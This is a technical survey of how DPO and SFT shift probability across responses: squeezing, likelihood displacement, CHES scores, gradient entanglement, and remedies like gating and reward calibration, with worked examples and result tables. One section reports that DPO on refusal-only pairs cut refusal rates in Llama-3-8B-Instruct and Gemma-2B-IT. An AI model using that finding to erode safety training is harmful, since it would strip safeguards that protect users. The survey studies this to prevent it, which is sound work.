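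Suppose four tokens, A, B, C and D, have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. A step of size one against D, the least likely, changes their logits by +0.80, +0.15, +0.04 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.780, 0.174, 0.042 and 0.004. Dividing these by their sum, 2.000, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the same step against A and an ordinary SFT step towards D.

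| Token | Start | Step against D | Step against A | SFT step towards D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.649 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.049 |

The step against D raises the probability of token A by 0.090, but only 0.008 of that comes from D. The rest comes from B, which loses 0.063, and C, which loses 0.019, although the training data contained nothing against either. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The step against A lowers A's probability and raises the other three, as one would expect of a penalty.

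For a small step against $y$, the log-probability of any other token $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ln p_i \approx s\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.664. When the step pushes D down, only A gains, because a token needs a probability above 0.654 to gain. When the step pushes A down, the threshold is below zero, so every other token gains. The sum is close to one when a single token dominates and close to zero when the distribution is flat. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model is confident and the rejected token is already unlikely.

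In this simple setting, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalised token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains probability, whatever the starting distribution. In their simulation of a classifier with 50 classes, a step that penalised the most likely class moved probability to the other likely classes. When the penalised class had a probability of about 0.00001, the step moved probability to the most likely class and lowered the probability of all the others, including some that had been fairly likely.

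The same formula describes SFT with the signs reversed. A step towards D also raises B and C, because A loses the probability that the others gain. But once the example token is the most likely at its position, a step towards it lowers every other token. This helps explain a pattern that Ren and Sutherland describe, in which responses similar to the example first gain probability during SFT and later lose it. They attribute the later decline to the shrinking residual, which weakens the indirect upward pull on similar responses. That explanation is incomplete, because the same residual also drives the decline.

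A step against an off-policy rejected response resembles the step against D, because the response is likely to contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. On-policy responses consist mostly of likely tokens, so a step against one is closer to the step against A. The difference is one of degree, because most tokens in an off-policy response are predictable from the tokens before them, and on-policy sampling sometimes picks unlikely ones.

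The difference also fades if training reuses the same pairs. As DPO makes a rejected response less likely, each further step pushes down a response that is already less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why the chosen response loses probability late in training. An SFT residual vanishes once the model has learned the example, but the residual at a rejected token approaches −1, so only the factor $1-a$ can weaken the push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the decomposition to models that take both images and text, argues that this factor often doesn't weaken the push enough when the model already gives the rejected answer a low probability. Mouiche and Bahi's method, gradient gating, is designed to detect such responses and shrink the step on them. The low learning rates usual in DPO also keep these steps small.

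### When the two steps cancel

These calculations leave out the chosen response. Suppose B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, both as the next token after the same text. The chosen token contributes $s(e_B - p)$ to the logits and the rejected token contributes $s(p - e_D)$. The current probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\Delta z = s(e_B - e_D)$$

The logit of B, the chosen token, rises by $s$, the logit of D, the rejected token, falls by $s$, and the other logits don't change. With $s$ at one, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.639, 0.326, 0.032 and 0.003. B's probability more than doubles, and that of A, the most likely token, falls instead of rising to take all the probability. For a small step, the chosen token's log-probability changes by $s(1 - p_c + p_r)$, which is never negative, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens.

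In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result. They show that if each response is a single token and training changes only the network's final layer, the chosen token's probability can never fall. They conclude that squeezing alone cannot explain likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two steps cancel when the preceding text is identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when it differs. They leave the interaction to future work.

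After the two responses diverge, the text preceding each token differs between them. If the model were a lookup table with separate logits for every preceding text, DPO would never lower the probability of a chosen token, however long the responses were. Displacement requires shared weights, which can link different tokens at one position or different positions in longer responses.

Squeezing can return when the example is extended to longer responses. Suppose the chosen response has B at one position and the rejected response has D at three. All four positions have the same starting probabilities and share weights so closely that every logit change applies to all of them. The step on the chosen token now offsets only one of the three reversed steps. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.870, 0.121 and 0.010, and D almost disappears. B has lost probability even though it is the chosen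 token. Real positions are never this alike, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) notes that applying the squeezing effect to structured responses of many tokens is still an assumption.

There is a general condition that holds for any network. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so a small step lowers the chosen response when

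$$g_c \cdot g_r > \lVert g_c \rVert^2$$

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement. The rejected response falls when $g_c \cdot g_r$ is less than $\lVert g_r \rVert^2$. Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the chosen response can fall only if the rejected one has the longer gradient. The paper suggests giving the chosen response more weight in the loss, in proportion to the ratio of the gradient lengths, so that both log-probabilities move in the intended direction. The condition for displacement does not explain why the gradients of two particular responses overlap.

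### Output vectors and hidden states

Razin and colleagues look for the explanation in the last stage of the network. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_i$ of the same length, and its logit is the dot product $W_i \cdot h$. When the model is trained to prefer a one-token answer $c$ to another, $r$, gradient descent moves the hidden state in the direction $W_c - W_r$. This raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors point in that direction, even if those tokens never appear in the preference data.

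Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden state of (−0.5, 3), and is trained on a preference for "No" over "Never". The output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never" is (1, 0.5). Adding this difference to the hidden state once gives (0.5, 3.5).

| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1.5) | 5.0 | 69% | 4.75 | 63% |
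| Never | (−2, 1) | 4.0 | 25% | 2.5 | 7% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 6% | 4.0 | 30% |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" has grown from 1 to 2.25, so the preference loss has improved, but most of the probability that "Never" lost has gone to "Yes". The first coordinate can be read as running from negative to affirmative, with "No" and "Never" both negative and "Never" more so. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes part of what they share and leaves a vector that points towards "Yes". Adding the same vector again raises "Yes" to 73% and lowers "No" to 27%. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where training to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

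They prove that displacement is stronger when the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens have a larger dot product, and when the output vectors of likely third tokens point in the direction $W_c - W_r$. The third tokens most aligned with that direction gain most. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

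The outcome in this example depends on the step size. "No" first rises to 72% and falls below its starting value only after about three quarters of the step, so a small enough step would have raised its probability as intended. The example also keeps the output vectors fixed. If they were trained at the same learning rate, "No" would get an additional push of $(1 - p_c + p_r)\lVert h \rVert^2$. This is 5.2 at the start, compared with 0.2 from the change in the hidden state, and 5.4 at the end, compared with −0.4, so "No" would still be gaining. The example therefore shows how a moving hidden state can displace the chosen token, but this would not happen if gradient descent also trained the output vectors of this three-token model. In a real network, the hidden state depends on all the layers below, and a step may move it much further relative to the output vectors.

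### The CHES score

In longer responses, the output vectors themselves link one position to another. All positions use the same vectors, so a change made to them at a rejected token also affects the chosen response. The size of this effect depends on the dot product of the hidden states at the two positions. Razin and colleagues add up these effects over every pair of positions and obtain a measure of how similar two responses are, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

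$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_c \cdot S_r - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

Here $S_c$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden states in place of gradients.

In the exact result, each dot product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. For a chosen and a rejected position, the coefficient is positive when both have the same next token, or when the model strongly favours the same third token at both. The second case involves squeezing, because a step against the rejected token raises the third token's probability at both positions. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive across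 several models and datasets, and they set them all to one.

Because of that simplification, the score is useful for ranking pairs but not for predicting whether the chosen response's probability will rise or fall. In the earlier example with D at three positions, $S_r$ is three times $S_c$, so the score is $2\lVert S_c \rVert^2$, and B's probability falls. If the rejected response has D at only two positions, the score is still positive, but B's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.21. The highest scores go to pairs whose rejected sum extends further in the direction of the chosen sum, which often means a longer rejected response. Similarity alone is not enough, since two identical responses have equal sums and score zero. For Llama-3-8B and a standard preference dataset, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected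 response tends to raise the score. A normalised version corrects for length by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

Training on one preference pair can also lower the probability of another pair's chosen token. Razin and colleagues show that this can happen in two ways for one-token responses to prompts with similar hidden states. That token may be the first pair's rejected token, or the first pair may involve two different tokens, if its chosen token is already more likely than its rejected token at the second pair's prompt. Displacement can therefore grow with the dataset even when no preferences conflict.

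A common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. With weight λ, this term adds $\lambda \lVert g_c \rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes, which can only push that log-probability upwards. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a loss of this kind largely suppressed the decline. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at one prompt against each other. It focuses on dot products between hidden states, on the grounds that hidden states reflect every weight outside the output layer.

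For longer responses, the theory is less informative about where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in probability of any response outside the preference pair, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and the researchers could not determine in general which responses would gain. The theory can be used to identify risky pairs, but not to predict whether the displacement will be benign or catastrophic.

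### How well the assumptions hold

Ren and Sutherland's formula is accurate for one small step. To explain thousands of steps, they assume that similarities are relatively stable, meaning that a training example that affects one text more than another early on continues to do so. They tested this on the digit network, using 200 images and 1,000 passes through the training data. The sizes of the similarities changed a lot, but after a messy first 30 or so passes, the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another stayed largely the same.

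Computing $K$ for a language model takes too much computation, so the researchers used an indirect measure. They divided the squared change in log-probabilities by the squared sizes of the other two factors, $A$ and $G$, which gives a lower limit on the size of $K$. They also tracked whether log-probabilities rose or fell on average. Both measures were fairly stable during SFT and DPO. This is weaker evidence than the digit test, because a lower limit can stay constant while $K$ itself changes. Both measures are also calculated from the same log-probability changes that the theory is supposed to explain. In addition, the lower limit doesn't show whether log-probabilities rose or fell. By this measure, training on ordinary sentences had a strong effect on scrambled word sequences, but it made them less likely.

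Razin and colleagues make a different simplification by treating the hidden state of every possible text as a separate set of numbers that training can adjust freely. In a real network, the same weights produce all hidden states, so changing one changes others, and some combinations of changes may be impossible. Ignoring the architecture makes the proofs manageable and lets them apply to any network with a standard output layer, but it also leaves out one of the ways texts influence each other. In the assumption's favour, the CHES score correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how much the probability of their chosen responses fell in real networks, where the assumption is false.

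The theorems also describe only the rate of change at one moment. In the three-token example, the probability of "No" rises at first but ends lower than it started. A score computed from the model before training may therefore miss displacement that appears later.

### The gradient-ratio argument

A simpler explanation of DPO's behaviour uses only the shape of the loss. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, write $x_1$ for the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss for one pair becomes

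$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

Differentiating with respect to each ratio and dividing the results gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell / \partial x_1}{\partial \ell / \partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

Once training has made the rejected ratio $x_2$ smaller than the chosen ratio $x_1$, the loss is steeper in $x_2$. If the chosen log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 3, the loss is about 150 times steeper in $x_2$ than in $x_1$. Feng and colleagues, who report no experiments, conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and that its result depends heavily on the probabilities after SFT.

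The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because gradient descent adjusts weights, not probability ratios. The gradient of $x_1$ with respect to the weights is $x_1$ times the gradient of the log-probability, $g_c$. Multiplying the slope by this gradient cancels the $x_1$ in the slope's denominator, and the same happens with $x_2$. The loss therefore has a slope of $-\beta(1-a)$ in the chosen log-probability and $+\beta(1-a)$ in the rejected one. These are equal in size throughout training, so the factor of 150 disappears. Even if the conclusion did follow, it could not explain displacement, because the loss always falls when $x_1$ rises.

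Later papers reuse the idea. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same inverse relation between slope and probability in its analysis of DPO's sensitivity to response length. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that, in the gradient with respect to the weights, DPO divides the gradient of each response's probability by that probability. It warns that the probabilities of unlikely rejected responses may therefore keep falling throughout training. This version is sound, but the effect is bounded. For a single token, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$, which never exceeds one. The derivative is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.20 for one at 0.80, so it is about five times as large for the unlikely token, the same asymmetry that appears in the residuals.

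*Rethinking DPO* (2025) applies the ratio approach to two modified losses. The first adds an SFT term on the chosen response, which leaves the slope with respect to the rejected probability unchanged. The second, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response's probability falls below its reference value. The penalty increases $1-a$, so it strengthens both the push against the rejected response and the support for the chosen one. Slopes with respect to probabilities again don't capture the full effect of an update, because an SFT term on the chosen response also changes the rejected response's probability whenever the dot product of the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$ is nonzero, and raises it when the dot product is positive.

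## Training experiments: which responses gain and lose probability

According to the theory, SFT should also raise the probability of responses that resemble its examples, and DPO may lower the probability of most responses while raising that of the most likely one. To test this, researchers pause training at regular intervals and use teacher forcing to measure the probability the model assigns to each text in a fixed set, including texts it never trains on.

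### Supervised fine-tuning raises more than its examples

Ren and Sutherland did this with six small models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They randomly drew 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements about conversations, and 5,000 from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 compared answers from several language models. SFT used only the prompts and the chosen responses.

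The researchers collected alternative responses to 500 of the training prompts. These included the rejected response, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen one, chosen responses to other questions and an unrelated English sentence. They also included the words of the chosen response in random order and a string of random words. After every 25 updates (100 training examples), the researchers computed the log-probability of each response given its prompt and averaged it over the 500 prompts.

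The average for the chosen responses rose throughout, from about −130 to −90. The averages for the rejected responses, the rephrasings and the unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then declined, while the average for the nonsense declined from the start. The theory predicts this pattern.

Among answers to other questions, those from the training set kept gaining probability on the wrong prompt, though more slowly than the right answer did. Ren and Sutherland propose this effect as a source of hallucination. Answers from the test set, which the model never trained on, rose in probability and then fell, like other fluent text.

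The contrast between the two groups is good evidence that training on an answer makes that answer more likely after unrelated questions. The experiment scored fixed texts and did not count errors, so it doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes. Even a log-probability of −90 is a probability of about 1 in $10^{39}$, so the model would almost never produce any of these responses word for word. A borrowed phrase or name could matter in practice, but an average over whole responses doesn't show which phrases became more likely.

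Ren and Sutherland also trained on other types of response in turn and recorded how the probabilities of the rest changed. Training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly changed the probabilities of others, whatever they were about. How similar two texts are to these networks seems to depend a good deal on which model wrote them, and less on their meaning than a reader might expect.

### Instruction tuning also changes the probability of prompts

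Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, measured larger models after a more typical training run. They compared the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with versions instruction-tuned for one pass over 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, a mixed instruction dataset. On examples from that training set, they computed the average log-probability per token separately for the prompts and the responses given their prompts.

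The distribution of response log-probabilities shifted noticeably only in Mistral and barely changed in Gemma and Llama. The prompts became less likely, although the loss excluded prompt tokens.

The small change in responses is compatible with the large one Ren and Sutherland measured. Their models were trained on the same 5,000 examples several times, and a rise of 40 in total log-probability is 0.4 per token if a response has 100 tokens. A base model also already predicts most tokens of a competent answer quite well, so the average can stay almost the same while a few tokens change a lot.

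Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the fall in prompt probability harms a model's understanding of instructions. They trained 525 models, trying 35 different weightings of prompt and response tokens on each of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat the standard loss in all 15 combinations, with an average relative gain of 6.55% across five benchmarks. Picking the best of 35 after seeing the scores inflates that figure. The best weightings left the probability of the training responses about the same or lowered it, so a closer fit to those responses does not explain the improvement.

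### DPO lowers almost everything that researchers track

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, every type of response they tracked lost probability, including the chosen ones. The rates of decline fit the theory. Rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings, and chosen responses fell more slowly than theirs. Rephrasings of chosen responses also fell more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, although DPO trained on neither. The gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening. The decline was worse after longer SFT.

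Some other outputs must have gained probability. To find them, Ren and Sutherland took the token that the model ranked highest at each position in each chosen response, given the prompt and the preceding words of that response. They then added up the log-probabilities of these top tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a bigger gain than SFT had produced for the chosen responses. For a response of 100 tokens, the typical top token's probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

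They call this a greedy response, but each top token follows the words of the chosen response, not the earlier top tokens, so the model would not write this text. The sum measures how concentrated the model's predictions are along one fixed text. It rises, as the squeezing effect predicts, but other causes of sharper predictions would raise it too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening explains why some preference-tuned models repeat themselves, but the sum doesn't measure repetition.

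Squeezing may not explain the whole decline in the probability of chosen responses. Because the model had already been trained on those responses during SFT, their probability should fall somewhat on average even at DPO's exact optimum.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and found that the decline extends to held-out pairs, where both responses had a lower average log-probability than after SFT. Memorisation of the training pairs therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

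Whether a chosen response gains probability also depends on how many preference pairs are used in a gradient step. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and most other responses hardly changed. However, one response similar in meaning to the chosen one gained noticeably, even though it wasn't in the data. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses lost probability.

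Kim and colleagues attribute this to semantic spillover, in which an update meant for one response also changes others with related meanings. A rejected response to one prompt may resemble the chosen response to another, so training on one pair can counteract training on the other, even if each pair looks fine on its own. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of shared meaning, because a larger batch also adds many other kinds of overlap.

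### Where the lost probability goes

When responses are long, it is hard to find out which ones gained probability. Razin and colleagues therefore used prompts that the model answers with one token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair. The table shows the average probability of the chosen token before training and at its lowest point.

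| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, several spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Other spellings of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
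| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Other spellings of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in probability in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is one of the least worrying, because the notable gains in that run all went to variants of the same word and a user would have seen the same answer. A vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" after a space. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never", tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability.

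The preferred response's probability fell even when training used one prompt and one-token answers, and it also fell in base models that had skipped SFT. Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses, conflicts between many examples or an SFT stage, to which earlier work had attributed it. However, training on one prompt is unlike any real use of DPO.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

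DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, the share of generated responses that were refusals dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. This happened even though none of the pairs ranked a compliant response above a refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it lowered the probability of "Never" to favour "No".

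Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. This is plausible for ordinary helpfulness data, because a question there has many acceptable answers and the chosen one is often just the better of two samples. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models on such tasks, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. Displacement is less likely to be harmless when the task is to refuse, because a response that isn't a refusal usually complies. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* describes another case, in which the chosen responses come from a much stronger model or from human experts. Developers then want the model to produce those answers, so a fall in their probability is a loss even if the replacements are passable.

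### When both probabilities rise

Gradient entanglement can cause two problems. One is displacement, and the other is that the rejected response gains probability, though less than the chosen one. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, DPO on summaries of Reddit posts lowered the average log-probabilities of both responses in held-out pairs for Llama-3 8B but raised both for Mistral 7B, mostly towards the end of training. The same paper also compares nine losses, mainly on Mistral 7B, and there it describes both log-probabilities as tending to fall under DPO, so the direction may not be a stable property of a model.

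If both responses become more likely, this is a problem when the model should never write the rejected one, because the loss improves even as that response gains probability. Both can rise only if the dot product of the two responses' gradients exceeds the squared length of the rejected response's gradient. Yang and colleagues computed these quantities for Llama-3-8B after SFT, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. The dot product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For about 18%, it was large enough that a small DPO step on that pair alone would have made both responses more likely.

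In a simpler experiment, *A Common Pitfall* tests how overlap in wording affects the result by training GPT-2 small, an old model with just over 100 million parameters, to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen answer gained probability when the chosen and rejected answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but lost probability when both continued with the same word, "sentiment". The loss was greater when the shared ending was longer.

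The decline may come from differences in the residuals at words the two answers share. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". DPO pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the chosen answer and down by 0.2 in the rejected one. If the two contexts share weights so closely that each push affects both, the net push is 0.1 downwards, even though the word has nothing to do with the preference. Each further shared word adds to the decline. The measured gradients fit this account, since they pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed and in nearly the same direction at some of the shared ones.

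However, the chosen answers fell in probability even though the dot products for the whole answers never became large enough to meet the paper's condition for a fall. The paper attributes this to a one-step approximation being too rough. The rise with one-word answers also contrasts with the falls that Razin and colleagues found, so short answers evidently don't guarantee either a rise or a fall. One difference is that most of the chosen tokens in Razin and colleagues' experiments started at 0.96 or more and had almost no room to rise, but this doesn't explain a drop to 0.03.

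### How the remedies work

Both DPO and its common variants push the weights towards the chosen response with some strength $d_c$ and away from the rejected one with some strength $d_r$. DPO makes the two strengths equal. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out which ratios avoid both kinds of entanglement. If the angle between the two gradients has a positive cosine $\rho$, a small step avoids lowering the chosen response and avoids raising the rejected one when

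$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_r \rVert}{\lVert g_c \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_r \rVert}{\lVert g_c \rVert}$$

Suppose the gradient for the rejected response is twice as long as the gradient for the chosen one, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The chosen response then gains probability while the rejected one loses it only if the ratio of the chosen gradient's weight to the rejected gradient's weight is between 1.6 and 2.5. DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses lose probability. At a ratio of 3, both gain. If the cosine is 0.3 instead, the range widens to between 0.6 and 6.7, so ordinary DPO raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, as intended.

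Several remedies change the ratio. An SFT term on the chosen response increases $d_c$. DPO-Shift reduces $d_r$ by multiplying $\Delta_r$, the rejected response's change in log-probability, by a factor below one. Yang and colleagues show that a smaller factor better protects the chosen response's probability but separates the two responses less well, and they recommend a value close to one.

Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO scales the gradient from each rejected response by a separate factor, which it updates during training. In one version the factor is $\sigma(50(s - 0.1))$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The factor is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. DPO therefore almost stops lowering the probability of a rejected response once it is unlikely, and the remaining update is close to SFT on the chosen response.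 A second version computes the factor from the response's least likely tokens, because the average can hide a few very unlikely ones.

Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, estimates the two gradient lengths during training and sets the ratio of strengths to $\lVert g_r \rVert / \lVert g_c \rVert$, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. *A Common Pitfall* had already proposed this ratio. To save time, Chen and colleagues measure the gradients only in the output layer or the last trainable layers. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without.

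Other remedies keep the same loss. SFT on both responses changes the model that DPO starts from, while filtering and on-policy sampling change the preference pairs.

### How well the remedies work

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, training for five or six passes over 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives the change in average log-probability relative to the model after SFT. Cal-DPO is a variant that pulls DPO's implicit reward towards a fixed target.

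| Method | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gating reverses the fall in the probability of chosen responses and nearly stops the fall for unrelated ones. Cal-DPO achieves almost as much without a gate, so limiting the growth of the gap between chosen and rejected responses may matter more than detecting unlikely responses. DPO-Shift had little effect here and did not narrow the gap, contrary to the trade-off Yang and colleagues derive. A factor near one would explain the small effect. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of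 multi-turn conversation, and in direct comparisons of answers.

SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses did not make the chosen ones more likely, but Ren and Sutherland proposed it as a remedy, and it improved the answers in their test. It is meant to reduce squeezing by making the rejected responses likely before DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, judges slightly preferred the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the rejected responses. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model trained on both in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. Ren and Sutherland also observed that the probability of other responses fell more slowly with this method, which the table confirms. Answers can therefore improve without the chosen responses becoming more likely.

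A method that makes DPO more like SFT may produce healthier-looking training curves but a worse model. In the Olmo 3 experiment, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered benchmark scores, while DPO on the same responses raised them. Mouiche and Bahi compared answers from gated and ungated models on 30 held-out prompts, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. With 30 prompts, chance alone typically shifts a win rate by about nine percentage points, so the lower win rates are weak evidence for gating. All 32 comparisons favoured gating, but they used the same prompts and only two models.

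Chen and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on larger models. Calibration raised DPO's average score from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0 on Pythia-2.8B, depending on a smoothing setting, and from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard errors on single tests range from about half a point to three points, so the Qwen result could be noise. A judge model rated Pythia-2.8B's open-ended answers better with calibrated DPO than with the baseline 70.6% of the time.

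The most striking gain, from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO on Mistral-7B, is hard to trust. Without calibration, the DPO model scored close to chance on two multiple-choice tests. On three tests, its scores were identical to two decimal places to those of a run with a different loss, which had failed completely and solved no arithmetic problems. Yet the DPO model solved 37.6% of those problems, a normal score. The 24.3 therefore looks like the result of a failed evaluation or a reporting error. Mistral-7B models trained with the other losses mostly scored about 36 with or without calibration.

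An added SFT term reliably raises the chosen response's probability. *A Common Pitfall* found this increase with all four tested losses that include some explicit support for the chosen log-probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* treats SFT and preference training as a single nested problem and reports gains in reasoning and summarisation. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by filtering the data.

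Their filter uses the CHES score, which ranks pairs by how similar the hidden states of the two responses are. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost the most in the highest-scoring one. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these losses.

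Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores made the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals drop again. The score mostly singled out pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. The dataset's existing labels would have identified these pairs too, so the score is likely to be more useful where no such labels exist. Discarding at least 85% of the data is also a major drawback if the pairs were expensive to collect.

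On-policy data should reduce squeezing, but it is not enough on its own. Llama's refusals fell by more than half after training on pairs that were all on-policy. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled responses from various other models, the chosen responses gained probability and refusals did not drop. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but a clear contrast between the two responses in each pair seems to have mattered more than their source.

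Squeezing may also affect reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own recent attempts. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing gradually concentrates probability on tokens that already dominate, leaving the model fewer alternative solutions to explore. If this is right, even fresh on-policy samples do not prevent squeezing. The paper's experiments train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 mathematics questions and track which competition problems it can solve during training.

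### Small models and fixed datasets

The models in these experiments have roughly 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and size alone doesn't predict the result. When Mouiche and Bahi ran ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M, 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The drop was thus about a hundred times larger in Qwen1.5-7B than in LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B. It is therefore risky to use any of these results to predict whether the changes would be larger or smaller in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

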